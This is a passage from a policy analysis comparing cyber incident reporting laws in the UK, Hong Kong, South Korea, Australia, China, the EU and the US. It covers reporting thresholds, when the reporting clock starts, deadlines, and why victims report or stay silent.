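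| | 2018 regulations | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Effect that counts | Significant impact on the continuity of the service | An effect on the operation or security of the systems behind the service, with an impact that is or is likely to be significant |
| Factors | Users, duration, area | The same three, plus the extent of the disruption and whether users' data is compromised |
| First notice | 72 hours | 24 hours |
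| Full notification | Same report | 72 hours |
| Notice to the national CSIRT | From the regulator, as soon as reasonably practicable | From the operator, at the same time |

According to the government's explanatory notes, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2026), the broader test is meant to include incidents that have compromised the integrity or security of a system. The law firm DAC Beachcroft gives the example of attackers positioning themselves for a later attack.

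Under the bill, an ordinary operator would have to report an incident only if it had affected the operation or security of its systems and its impact was at least likely to be significant. One speaker in the debate overstated the change, telling the committee that operators would have to report any incident "capable of having" an adverse effect. That phrase comes from the bill's new definition of an incident, which is broader than the reporting test. A water company that caught an intruder early might reasonably conclude that no significant impact was likely, and not report the intrusion. Data centres would also have to report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact, which would include near misses.

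The bill requires less technical detail than CIRCIA would. The full notification covers the timing, nature and impact of the incident, and any incident at another regulated company that caused it. Threat indicators are not specifically required, though operators must add whatever they think would help the regulator. Unlike NIS2, the bill does not require a final report after a month. The UK could therefore learn of an incident quickly but never receive a full account of its cause, unless a regulator asks for one.

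The UK bill lets the authorities warn other regulated companies and send the operator information that would help it deal with the attack. According to the government's notes to the bill, the warnings must leave out confidential information and anything that could harm the victim's security or commercial interests (UK Government, 2025). If the authorities inform the public, they need only protect the security of regulated companies, so they could publish something commercially embarrassing. The bill doesn't require the authorities to do any of this, so a British regulator could read a report and take no action. CISA, by contrast, would have to review each CIRCIA report immediately.

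The bill would also cover managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems. These providers, along with data centres and certain online businesses, would have to notify customers likely to have been harmed by an incident and explain why they thought so. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) warns that customers may mistake these notices for scams, since both often ask people to change their passwords. Its evidence comes from a survey by Exclaimer, which sells email software, but the worry is reasonable.

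Another stated aim is better data on attacks, including those where criminals hold a company to ransom, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament*. Yet the bill's list of what incident reports must contain does not mention ransom demands or payments. In 2025 the Home Office consulted on a separate duty to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours and a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

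The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. It had been in development for more than five years, and in October the House of Lords defeated the government twice (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Peers wanted regular reviews of the law and a register of foreign powers that threaten British cybersecurity. A Lords committee called the bill's scope "limited", and critics have noted that it leaves out most of the public sector. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December.

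The government was still changing the bill that autumn. On 19 October it tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules would follow consultation with industry. As introduced, the bill would have let the CSIRT alert the relevant authority in any country where an incident was likely to have a significant impact. The government moved to restrict this international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The restriction should keep sensitive details from hostile governments, but it could leave some friendly countries without a warning.

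After the bill passes, further regulations will bring its duties into force in phases, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Until those duties start, a British electricity company still has 72 hours to report an incident and need not report an intrusion that has not significantly affected its service.

### Hong Kong and South Korea

Hong Kong's Protection of Critical Infrastructures (Computer Systems) Ordinance took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers designated operators in eight sectors, including energy, banking, transport and health care, as well as operators of some other important sites. They must report an incident within 12 hours of becoming aware of it if it has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, the infrastructure's core function, and within 48 hours if it otherwise endangers a critical computer system. A full written report is due within 14 days. The government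 first proposed deadlines of two and 24 hours, but extended both after businesses said they needed the time to deal with the attack. The commissioner who receives the reports can also investigate an incident and order the operator to take remedial steps.

South Korea's main rule applies to telecoms and online service companies, while a separate law covers designated critical infrastructure. Since August 2024, companies under the main rule have had 24 hours from learning of an intrusion to report it to the science ministry or the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which helps victims and investigates attacks. They must report any further facts within 24 hours of confirming them. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, missed the deadline in the rule's first big test. It found malicious software on its systems late on 18 April 2025 but did not report the attack until the afternoon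 of 20 April. The maximum fine for a late report was 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial amount for a company of that size. In October 2025 the government announced plans to raise penalties and let investigators enter a company when there were signs of hacking, even without a report. That would make the authorities less dependent on victims coming forward, but it would also make KISA look more like a police force to the companies it is meant to help.

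### Ransomware intelligence in Australia

Australia separates the incident report from the ransom payment report, as CIRCIA would, but has put the two duties in different laws.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which Parliament expanded in 2021, requires operators to report cyber incidents. The duty has applied to most of the operators it covers since July 2022. An operator must report an incident within 12 hours of becoming aware of it if the incident has had a "significant impact" on the asset's availability, meaning that it has materially disrupted essential goods or services. The limit is 72 hours if the incident has affected, or is likely to affect, the asset less severely, for example by compromising the confidentiality or integrity of its data.

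Suppose ransomware locks a port's cargo system at noon on Monday, stopping ships from unloading, and the port's managers know about it immediately. The port must report the attack by midnight. If intruders had instead copied the port's security plans without disrupting its work, it would have until noon on Thursday. The port can report by telephone if it also sends a written record within 84 hours of the call in the first case, or 48 hours in the second.

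The reports go to the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also runs the country's cybersecurity centre. The government told Parliament that it wanted to build an overall picture of threats to critical infrastructure. The 12-hour deadline suits a different purpose, letting the government respond while a service is down. It is poorly suited to espionage, because the theft of a power company's network plans gets the longer deadline even though the thief may be more dangerous than a criminal who causes a two-hour outage.

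Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 added a duty to report ransom payments, which began on 30 May 2025. It applies to businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million, and to operators already required to report incidents, whatever their turnover. They must report within 72 hours of making a ransom payment or learning that somebody else made one on their behalf. The report covers the attack, the demand, the payment and any communication with the extortionists. Gifts and services count as payments. The law does not ban ransom payments, and it limits how the government may use the reports.

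CIRCIA would require victims to report a ransom payment within 24 hours, but it would cover only critical infrastructure. Australia allows more time and covers a far larger group of businesses, which makes sense if the aim is to understand the business of ransomware. The government can learn as much about a gang's prices and payment accounts from a clothing wholesaler's payment as from a power company's. However, the longer deadline gives investigators less chance of tracing or freezing the money, because criminals can move virtual currency within minutes.

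A 2023 consultation paper proposed that businesses report ransom demands as well as payments, but the final law covers only payments. A wholesaler that refuses to pay and restores its files from backups has nothing to report under this act. The government will therefore learn much less about victims who refuse than about those who pay, so the reports alone can't show what share of victims pay or whether that share is falling. Leaving out demands spares many businesses a report, which is probably why the government dropped them.

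The government said it would focus on educating businesses until the end of 2025 and act only against the worst failures to report. Since January 2026 it has taken a stricter approach to compliance.

### State control in China

China's national reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in the country or provides services through one, which includes nearly every business with a website. The measures sort incidents into four grades, and their reporting deadlines apply only to incidents that reach at least the second-lowest grade, "relatively major". An incident reaches that grade if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than 1 million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan.

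China's deadlines depend on who the victim is. An operator of critical infrastructure must report to its sector's authority and the police within one hour. Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own ministry's cybersecurity office, and most other operators have four hours to tell the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If a critical infrastructure incident reaches one of the top two grades, the sector authority must pass the report to the national regulator and the police ministry within half an hour. The American rules also require agencies to share reports, but CISA would have 24 hours to do so.

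The first report must cover the affected system, the type and grade of the incident, the harm so far and what the operator has done about it. For ransomware, it must also include the amount demanded and how and when the criminals want it paid. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest later. The operator has 30 days after it finishes dealing with the incident to send a full analysis of the cause, the response and who was responsible.

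Much of this resembles what other governments ask for, and a fast report could help a Chinese hospital as much as an Indian one. The case for calling it state control rests on what the measures count as harm and who receives the reports. The measures grade incidents by damage to computers and data, but also by how widely illegal or harmful information spreads from a hacked website. In China that category includes political content, so a hacked government homepage can be serious because of what it displays. Outside critical infrastructure, reports go mainly to the body that also censors the internet. The measures' stated aims are to reduce losses and protect national cybersecurity, and the link to political control is an inference from the grading criteria and the choice of recipient.

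The government responded to complaints about the burden. Its 2023 draft gave every operator one hour to report, but the final version keeps that limit only for critical infrastructure. To encourage reporting, the final version also lets authorities reduce or waive the penalty for an operator that had reasonable defences, followed its emergency plan and reported on time. An operator that hides an incident and so makes the harm worse faces heavier punishment. Because leniency is at the authorities' discretion, a company deciding whether to report within the hour cannot know whether the report will protect it.

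## How serious must an incident be before it has to be reported?

Authorities don't need to hear about most incidents, so every reporting law has to define which ones must be reported. Lawmakers have mostly done this in four ways: by the harm an incident has done, the harm it could do, a list of incident types, or numbers such as users affected or money lost. Many laws combine these.

### Four kinds of threshold

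The proposed CIRCIA rule judges an incident by its actual effects, because CISA reads the statute as excluding incidents that only could have caused harm. This test is fairly easy to apply, since an operator can usually see whether something has stopped working. But harm that staff prevent does not count, even if an intruder was about to shut down a water plant when engineers disconnected the network.

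NIS2 also covers possible effects, through the phrase "capable of causing". In *Defining the reporting threshold for a cybersecurity incident under the NIS Directive*, Schmitz-Berndt (2023) argues that this makes the duty easier to apply, since an operator no longer has to establish whether harm has occurred. But the operator now has to judge what could have happened, and the directive contains no guidance on how to do so. An operator that underestimates how far an intruder got will conclude in good faith that nothing severe was possible.

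Before NIS2, Germany used a test based on an incident's possible effects, and its legislature gave operators practical guidance on applying it. An incident could be significant if handling it took extra staff or outside help. Everyday spam and common malware that ordinary antivirus software detected did not count. Operators were also expected to consider whether a report could warn others in time.

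India's directions list the types of incident that must be reported, but a list can miss techniques invented later. CISA rejected a list of attack methods for this reason. It also declined to make novelty or sophistication part of the test, although Congress had told it to consider both. Attackers return to old techniques, and a victim may not know in the first few days whether the technique used against it is new.

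The EU's 2018 rule for online marketplaces, search engines and cloud companies relied mainly on numerical thresholds. Companies had to report an incident if it caused more than 5 million lost user-hours, compromised data or services for more than 100,000 users, or caused a single user losses of more than €1 million. They also had to report incidents that created a risk to public safety. Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument, but they can exclude very large incidents. A cloud service failure that affected a million people for four hours would have caused only 4 million lost user-hours, which was below the threshold.

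National authorities told the EU's reviewers that "hardly any incident" had reached the 2016 directive's reporting thresholds in two years. Luxembourg's regulator, which covers every sector except finance, told Schmitz-Berndt in December 2021 that it had never received a report, although several Amazon companies have their main EU base in Luxembourg. In 2024, European companies were still debating whether the remedy should be fixed numerical thresholds, numerical thresholds that vary by sub-sector, or no numerical thresholds at all, according to ECSO's *NIS2 Implementation Workshop Incident Reporting Voice of Industry* (2024).

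### Five hard cases

The table shows how one rule of each kind applies to five difficult cases, assuming that the rule covers the victim. The results for India follow the literal wording of its list, without the more lenient advice that CERT-In published later.

| Incident | Actual effect (CIRCIA proposal) | Possible effect (NIS2) | List (India) | Numbers (EU digital rule, 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
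| An intruder waits without disrupting anything | Probably, if the access is persistent | Yes, if severe disruption was possible | Yes | Only if it affects enough users or endangers the public |
| An attack fails | No | Usually not | Yes, for targeted probing of critical networks | No |
| Attackers enter through a supplier | Yes | Yes, if severe harm was possible | Yes | Only if it passes a threshold |
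| A faulty update stops the service | No, once the operator knows the cause | Yes, if the disruption is severe | Probably not, since the list mainly describes attacks | Yes, if users lose enough hours |
| Ransomware reaches only office computers | Yes, if it locks a core business system | Only if severe harm was possible | Yes | Rarely |

Volt Typhoon is the best-known example of an intruder that gains access and then waits. American agencies said in February 2024 that this group, which they link to the Chinese state, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. It had kept access to some of them for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a future conflict. Rules that require a report only when an incident disrupts service, such as the UK's 2018 regulations, do not cover this kind of intrusion while the intruder is waiting.

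CIRCIA would probably cover it, because CISA would typically treat persistent unauthorised access as a substantial loss of confidentiality, even if the water is still running. Brief access could count too if the intruder reached something valuable enough, such as the server that controls accounts across the network. But this reading appears in CISA's commentary, not in the text of the rule. CISA also thinks that an operator probably wouldn't have to report an intruder it caught quickly, before much else happened. Operators would have to decide how long access must last to count as "persistent".

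Operators can't report an intrusion they haven't detected, whatever the threshold. Volt Typhoon used its victims' own administrative tools, which made its activity hard to distinguish from that of ordinary staff.

Failed attacks are the easiest to exempt from reporting because there are so many. CISA's examples of incidents that operators would not normally report include blocked phishing emails and malware that antivirus software isolates before it runs. NIS2 makes reporting near misses voluntary. The US grid standard is unusual in requiring reports of attempts. FERC (2018) wanted these reports because failed attempts might help attackers harm the grid later.

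Ignoring failed attacks means losing useful warnings, though. The best-defended operators see attacks that would have succeeded elsewhere, but a rule based on actual harm collects most of its reports from operators whose defences failed. Schmitz-Berndt gives the example of a honeypot, a decoy computer that a company sets up to study attackers. Someone who breaks into it does no damage there but could use the same method on another company's real systems. The grid standard offers a workable compromise by requiring operators to report attempts only when they target the more important systems.

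The CIRCIA proposal would require organisations to report a breach at a supplier that gives an attacker access to their systems, even if no further harm follows. CISA argues that such attacks can cause damage on a national scale while barely affecting each customer. This test would make it harder for defence contractors to justify not reporting the SolarWinds code on the grounds that they had seen no data leave.

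The supplier itself would have to report only if CIRCIA covered it and it suffered a substantial incident of its own. CISA says that harm to many customers could count as one if it disrupted the supplier's business badly enough. Without a report from the supplier, CISA would have to work out what happened from the customers' reports. The customers would not need proof of how the attackers got in, only a reasonable belief.

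Whether an incident must be reported can also depend on its cause. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. NIS2 and the American bank rule cover failures like this whether or not anyone meant harm. CIRCIA applies only to events "without lawful authority", so an operator that knew a supplier had made an honest mistake would not have to report it. An operator that reasonably believed it might be under attack would have to report, but CrowdStrike said within hours that the outage was not an attack, so few operators would have stayed in doubt for long.

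That limit is sensible for an agency that hunts attackers, but it means America's general reporting law would have produced hardly any reports about one of the largest computer failures in history.

Ransomware on office computers can stop an essential service without touching the equipment that provides it. Several companies asked CISA to count only incidents that affect critical systems. CISA refused, partly because each operator would then have had to decide in advance which of its systems were critical. Colonial Pipeline's precautionary shutdown after an attack on its office computers supports CISA's view. Under the proposal, a shutdown like that would count as an effect of the attack. Ransomware on two laptops that staff quickly wipe would probably be too minor to report.

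### The arithmetic of broad and narrow tests

A broad test catches more of the serious incidents than a narrow one, but also many more trivial ones. Suppose, for illustration, that operators have 10,000 incidents in a year, of which 100 are serious. A broad test might catch 95 of the serious incidents and 1,980 of the others, while a narrow test might catch 60 of the serious ones and 99 of the others.

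| | Broad test | Narrow test |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents reported | 95 | 60 |
| Other incidents reported | 1,980 | 99 |
| Total reports | 2,075 | 159 |
| Share of reports that are serious | 4.6% | 38% |
| Serious incidents missed | 5 | 40 |

The broad test catches nearly all of the 100 serious incidents, but more than nineteen out of twenty reports are about ordinary ones. Serious incidents are so rare that even a modest share of the 9,900 ordinary incidents far outnumbers them.

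The broad test brings in 35 more serious incidents than the narrow one and 1,916 more reports, or about 55 for each additional serious incident. At the three hours per report that CISA assumed for its own rule, operators would spend about 5,700 extra hours, roughly a year's work for three people. Whether the extra reporting is worth the time depends on what the 35 incidents are. It would easily be worth it if one of them gave early warning of another attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline.

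The agency can reduce its own workload by sorting the reports. Suppose a quick first check, by software or a junior analyst, keeps 80 percent of the serious reports and 10 percent of the others. Analysts then have 274 reports to read closely. Of these, 76 are serious, which is more serious reports than the agency would have received under the narrow test. Sorting doesn't reduce the operators' work, because they have already written all 2,075 reports. It also works only if a serious incident looks serious in the first report, when the victim may know very little.

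### Would agencies drown in reports?

When the EU was negotiating its NIS2 directive, the European Commission wanted operators to report incidents that could cause harm, as well as significant threats that had not yet led to an incident. The European Parliament's draft limited the duty to incidents that had caused harm. Bart Groothuis, the member who led Parliament's work on the directive, warned that a medium or large organisation could face tens or even hundreds of significant threats a day. Parliament also worried that reading so many notifications would distract authorities from dealing with incidents. The final directive still requires operators to report incidents that could cause harm, but makes reporting threats voluntary.

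Schmitz-Berndt replies that nobody had produced evidence of such a flood. Germany already required reports of possible harm, and its authority received only 419 in the year to May 2020. That figure is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the threshold was well chosen, because it could be low if operators ignored the duty. The German law covered far fewer organisations than NIS2 does, and estimates of the increase across the EU range from seven to forty times. Forty times the German figure would still be fewer than 17,000 reports a year, or about 46 a day, which a well-staffed national agency could probably manage.

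At CISA's meetings in June 2026, American companies made the same complaint as Parliament. CISA had argued in its proposal that the minimum effects in the statute were high enough to exclude routine incidents. It also said it would interpret the business disruption test as requiring some degree of seriousness, though writing that requirement into the rule would reassure companies' lawyers more.

A broad test can help the agency detect an attacker who tries many operators, which is a better argument for it than the lack of a flood of reports. Such an attacker may leave only a trivial trace at each operator, but the arithmetic above treats each incident as serious or trivial on its own. Suppose one group makes a minor intrusion at 40 water companies. Under the narrow test, which catches 1 percent of minor incidents, the agency would expect 0.4 reports. If the companies report independently,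 it has only about a 6 percent chance of receiving the two or more reports it would need to notice a connection. Under the broad test, it would expect eight reports.

Those eight reports are among the 1,980 classed as less important in the table. They become valuable only if the agency compares them and they share a detail, such as a server address. With a broad threshold and vague reports, the agency would receive many reports but be unable to see the pattern. A short form for minor incidents, with a few technical details and no narrative, would suit this purpose better than the full CIRCIA report.

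### The 2023 model definition

The Cyber Incident Reporting Council, a group of US agencies that Congress set up under CIRCIA, tried to write one threshold for the whole federal government. The Department of Homeland Security sent the result to Congress in September 2023. According to TechTarget's *DHS Tackles Cyber Incident Reporting Inconsistencies With Report to Congress* (2023), which reprints the text, a cyber incident is reportable if it leads to any of the following, or "if still under the covered entity's investigation, could reasonably lead to" one:

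- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a system, network or industrial control technology that the rule covers
- a disruption of the operator's business or services, or a significant adverse impact on them, including one that could seriously affect public health or safety
- the exposure of private personal information about a significant number of people
- a potential disruption to the operations of other critical infrastructure.

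The definition explicitly includes signs that attackers have compromised the systems of a customer or other outside party, and disruption caused by a compromised cloud or service provider. CISA later copied the definition's exclusions almost word for word into the CIRCIA proposal, including the one for security tests requested by the system's owner. Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) notes that breaches of adequately encrypted data are also exempt.

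Under the clause about investigations, a reasonable possibility of harm is enough to require a report while the operator is still finding out what happened. Once the operator knows, it has to report only if the incident caused actual harm or endangers other infrastructure. A power company that found an intruder like Volt Typhoon would probably have to report even after a full investigation, if an outage could stop the local water supply.

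The model contains no numbers, so each agency would still decide what "substantial" and "significant" mean, and two regulators could expect different reports even if they adopted the same wording. According to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, the council had found that agencies already interpreted terms such as "substantial loss" and "serious impact" differently.

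CISA also borrowed much of the rest of the model, but left out both references to possible harm. Suppose a hospital finds an intruder and cannot yet tell whether the attacker has copied patient records. The model would require a report if a serious loss of data was reasonably possible, whereas under CIRCIA the hospital could wait until it reasonably believed that one of the listed effects had occurred.

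## When should the clock start, and how long should it run?

Reporting laws usually set deadlines in hours, but how soon a company must report also depends on the clock trigger, the moment the deadline starts running. A company that must report within one hour of formally deciding that something serious has happened may report later than a company that must report within 72 hours of first reasonably believing it.

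### From the attack to the formal decision

The table lists the main triggers for incident reports, roughly in the order an operator would reach them.

| Trigger | When the clock starts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The incident happens, even if nobody has noticed it | US electricity form DOE-417 |
| Detection | Somebody notices signs of an incident | India ("noticing"), US defence contracts ("discovery") |
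| Reasonable belief | Staff have good grounds to think a reportable incident has happened, without proof | CIRCIA |
| Awareness | A first assessment makes the operator reasonably certain that the incident is reportable | NIS2, as the European Commission explains it for digital businesses |
| Determination | The company decides that the incident meets the threshold | US grid standard, US bank rule |
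| Classification | The company checks the incident against set criteria and finds it "major" | DORA |

The word a rule uses for its trigger doesn't reliably show when the clock starts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes India's trigger as awareness, the same term the EU uses, but means the moment an organisation notices an incident. In the EU, awareness comes only after a first assessment. Some American defence contractors have taken "discovery" to mean the end of an internal review.

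CISA has not defined "reasonable belief", because it thinks the right moment depends on the facts, but it gives guidance in its Federal Register commentary (2024). A company that is locked out of its systems and receives a ransom demand has a reasonable belief at once. Other companies may first need to rule out an innocent cause or see how far the damage extends, which CISA expects to take "hours, not days". It expects technical staff, not executives, to make this judgement. Several companies had argued that reasonable belief means confirmation. CISA replied that it is a much lower standard, and that Congress would have written "confirmation" if it had wanted that.

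CISA also warned that a 24-hour deadline that starts at confirmation can fall later than a 72-hour deadline that starts at reasonable belief, because confirmation may come days or weeks after reasonable belief. The choice of trigger matters most for espionage, because a spy who quietly copies files leaves only hints, and investigators may need weeks to be sure. It matters less for ransomware, which usually comes with a ransom note, so a company may notice the attack and confirm it in a single morning.

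Ransom payment reports have a simpler trigger. CISA would start the clock when the victim sends the money, even if it goes to an intermediary first, because the victim can easily tell when it sent the money but may not know when the criminals received it.

### One attack on four continents

Suppose an electricity company has businesses in the United States, the EU, India and Australia that share a network. At hour 0 its security software flags an unusual login on that network. At hour 10 staff confirm that ransomware has locked control-centre computers and cut off customers in all four places. At hour 60 the company pays the ransom.

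The table assumes that every law covers the company, that NIS2 is in force in its EU country, and that CISA keeps the deadlines it proposed.

| Report | Deadline | Trigger assumed | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, incident | 6 hours from noticing | Alert, hour 0 | Hour 6 |
| US, grid standard CIP-008 | 1 hour from determination | Confirmation, hour 10 | Hour 11 |
| US, form DOE-417 | 1 hour from the incident | Power cut, hour 10 | Hour 11 |
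| Australia, incident | 12 hours from awareness | Confirmation, hour 10 | Hour 22 |
| EU, early warning | 24 hours from awareness | Confirmation, hour 10 | Hour 34 |
| EU, incident notification | 72 hours from awareness | Confirmation, hour 10 | Hour 82 |
| US, CIRCIA incident report | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Confirmation, hour 10 | Hour 82 |
| US, CIRCIA ransom payment report | 24 hours from payment | Payment, hour 60 | Hour 84 |
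| Australia, ransom payment report | 72 hours from payment | Payment, hour 60 | Hour 132 |
| EU, final report | One month from the notification | Notification sent at hour 82 | About day 34 |

India's report is due four hours before the company knows it is dealing with ransomware, and the European early warning is due 28 hours after India's report. Ten of those 28 hours arise because the European clock starts later, and the other 18 because the European deadline is longer.

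Several of these deadlines could change. If the alert looked like a false alarm and staff noticed nothing wrong until hour 10, India's report would be due at hour 16. If the DOE-417 clock started at the intrusion, that report could have been due before the power went out. If staff reasonably believed at hour 3 that the incident was reportable, the CIRCIA incident report would be due at hour 75. The company could also send CISA a joint report on the attack and the payment by hour 82, instead of taking the extra two hours allowed for a separate payment report.

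The grid standard gives companies the most leeway over timing, because it sets no limit on how long they may take to determine that an incident is reportable. If an internal committee made that decision only at hour 130, the one-hour report would be due at hour 131, more than two days after the 72-hour report to CISA. The company could hardly defend that delay after a power cut, but it might be able to after an ambiguous intrusion.

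### How a company can put off the decision

A company can delay a determination without lying. It can schedule the committee meeting for next week, ask the lawyers for a second opinion, or wait for the investigators' full report.

American regulators have addressed this most fully in the SEC's (2023) rule on how listed companies inform investors. According to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023), a company must disclose a material incident within four business days of determining that it is material, and must make that determination "without unreasonable delay". The SEC had first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable" but changed the wording after companies raised concerns about timing. In the speech *Cybersecurity Disclosure*, SEC official Gerding (2023) recalled the commission's view that judging materiality takes "an informed and deliberative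 process".

The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include holding a board committee's meeting later than normal and rewriting internal procedures to allow more time for judging severity, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*. JD Supra's *SEC Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity* notes that a company also cannot wait just because it has more to investigate or does not yet know the full extent of the incident.

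CISA's proposal would require operators to do their preliminary analysis "as soon as reasonably practicable", the phrase the SEC dropped. JD Supra's *CISA Cyber Incident Reporting* welcomed CISA's acknowledgement that companies need some time for this analysis. Either agency's wording leaves a company and its regulator to argue afterwards about what was reasonable.

Regulation SCI, a separate SEC rule for stock exchanges and similar businesses, leaves much less room for dispute. An exchange must notify the SEC of an intrusion within 24 hours unless it immediately determines that the effect is minor, according to O'Melveny's *Failure to Comply with SEC Regulation SCI's Cyber Intrusion Reporting Requirements* (2024). In April 2021, Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, spent four days analyzing an intrusion through a previously unknown software flaw. It found no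 evidence that the attackers had entered its network and classed the event as minor. The SEC contacted the company about the flaw two days later, according to Cooley's *SEC Remains Focused on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024).

The company and nine subsidiaries paid $10 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the charges. Two SEC commissioners thought the penalty was too large for such a small violation. They had a point about the harm, since the intrusion apparently did not spread. But the SEC found out about the intrusion only because its staff were already assessing reports of similar flaws elsewhere, and a report on the first day could have helped them. The exchange spent four days finding out whether it was safe itself, which did not establish whether others were.

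DORA generally caps the delay at 24 hours from awareness. The grid standard would benefit from a fixed limit too, because it is easier to enforce than a ban on unreasonable delay. The regulator only has to establish when the company became aware, rather than judge whether its internal deliberations took too long.

### What a fast report gains and costs

The best argument for a short deadline is that it gives other operators time to protect themselves before the same attackers reach them, provided the report has enough technical detail to be useful.

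A fast report can also save evidence. Restarting a computer erases its memory, and rebuilding it destroys most of what the intruder left behind. An authority that hears early can ask for copies before this happens. But a duty to preserve evidence, like those in India's directions and CIRCIA, protects much of the same evidence without a fast report.

DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a technology industry association, argues that Europe's early warnings take staff away from investigating and containing attacks, and give authorities "premature or incomplete reports they cannot meaningfully act on". The association wants one standard deadline of 72 hours, starting only when the company confirms the incident.

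CISA acknowledges that rushing a report could interfere with the first response, and that some early conclusions will turn out to be wrong. How long a report takes depends on what information it requires. Somebody who knows the incident can fill in an EU early warning in minutes, but CISA's full incident report would take hours. At a small water utility, the person filling in the form may also be the one trying to restore the computers.

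Some evidence suggests that basic facts take longer than three days to establish. More than half of the defence contractors' reports that GAO studied left unclear whether the attack had succeeded, although some companies may have found out later and not reported it. Intercontinental Exchange took four days to reach a conclusion about one intrusion.

Some delays are far longer than any of these deadlines. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022), a paper on insurance data, notes that a major incident at the hotel company Marriott occurred in 2014 but became public only in 2018, and that some incidents take five to ten years to surface. It suggests that victims may not realise they have been attacked, may not know what the attackers took, or may keep quiet to protect their reputation. A deadline puts pressure on companies that would rather keep quiet, but it does not help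 a company notice an intruder, so cutting the deadline from 72 hours to 24 would shorten only the last part of a long delay.

### Do staged reports solve the problem?

Staged reporting deals fairly well with the worry about accuracy if the first report can be nearly empty. Under CISA's proposal, a company could write that the flaw the attackers exploited was "unknown at this time", then send the answer once it had one. It would also have to correct anything it had reported that proved materially wrong, such as details of the attackers' methods or identity. Some companies asked for a way to tell CISA that an incident they had reported was not reportable, and CISA plans to let them do this in a supplemental report.

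The proposal is less clear about when supplemental reports are due. The law requires them "promptly", which CISA interprets in one passage as within 24 hours of the event that makes an update necessary, and in another as "without delay or as soon as possible". A utility that identifies the exploited flaw on a Friday night can't tell whether it must report by Saturday night. A 24-hour limit on every significant finding would also bring back the pressure that supplemental reports are supposed to relieve.

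Staged reporting still diverts staff, and can make the problem worse. DIGITALEUROPE objects mainly to the number of steps. According to *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025), authorities in the EU can also ask for status updates at any time after the first two reports. The paper adds that authorities will probably need to plan how to sort incoming reports.

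DIGITALEUROPE's alternative would work tolerably well for ransomware. In the example above, the 72 hours from confirmation would end at hour 82, when the EU's incident notification is due anyway, so the authorities would lose only the early warning at hour 34. But for a quiet intrusion that takes three weeks to confirm, the first report might not arrive until day 24. By then the attackers could have used the same method on many other companies.

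The association has a stronger case on the number of hours. The European Commission has proposed giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report personal data breaches, and DIGITALEUROPE says this would bring no meaningful relief while other laws keep their shorter deadlines. Starting the clock early but requiring only a very short first form would address more of its complaint than extra hours would, and authorities would still hear about espionage before the investigation ends.

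No authority appears to have published a figure for how often first reports turn out to be wrong. GAO's figure for follow-up reports from defence contractors does not measure this, because a follow-up may add facts without correcting any, and a company that never follows up may have left its mistakes in place. Under NIS2, authorities should be able to measure it by comparing the early warning, notification and final report they will hold on the same incident.

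## What makes a victim report rather than stay silent?

Thresholds and deadlines matter only if the victim decides to report. A company that finds an intruder usually knows before any authority does, and can often keep the intrusion secret.

### A simple calculation

Suppose an operator considers only money. Reporting costs it staff time, legal fees and some risk of lawsuits, fines or bad press. In return, the authority may help it recover. Silence costs nothing unless somebody finds out, and then the operator pays a penalty. It therefore reports if:

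cost of reporting − value of help < chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose an operator would lose $2 million by reporting and get help worth $0.2 million, so reporting has a net cost of $1.8 million. If it has a 5 percent chance of being caught and the penalty is $15 million, silence costs it $0.75 million on average, so it stays silent. If legal protections cut the cost of reporting to $0.5 million, the net cost falls to $0.3 million and the operator reports.

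A government could also change the operator's mind in other ways. The table shows how far each figure would have to move to do so if the others stayed the same.

| Figure | At the start | Needed for the operator to report |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting | $2 million | Below $0.95 million |
| Value of help | $0.2 million | Above $1.25 million |
| Chance of being caught | 5% | Above 12% |
| Penalty | $15 million | Above $36 million |

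A victim that conceals an attack is more likely to be caught if the attack was ransomware than if it was espionage. Ransomware often stops a service that customers use, and many gangs publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, while a spy who copies files has good reason to keep the theft secret. The model therefore predicts that victims will stay silent more often about espionage, which other operators are also less likely to detect on their own.

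Real companies don't always calculate like this. Many report because the law requires it, and others are late because they are disorganised. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems*, a 2026 review of 14 academic sources, lists causes of delay that include the gap between what forensic investigators produce and what the legal form requires. Simplifying the form might narrow that gap, which larger fines would do little to address.

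### Laube and Böhme's model

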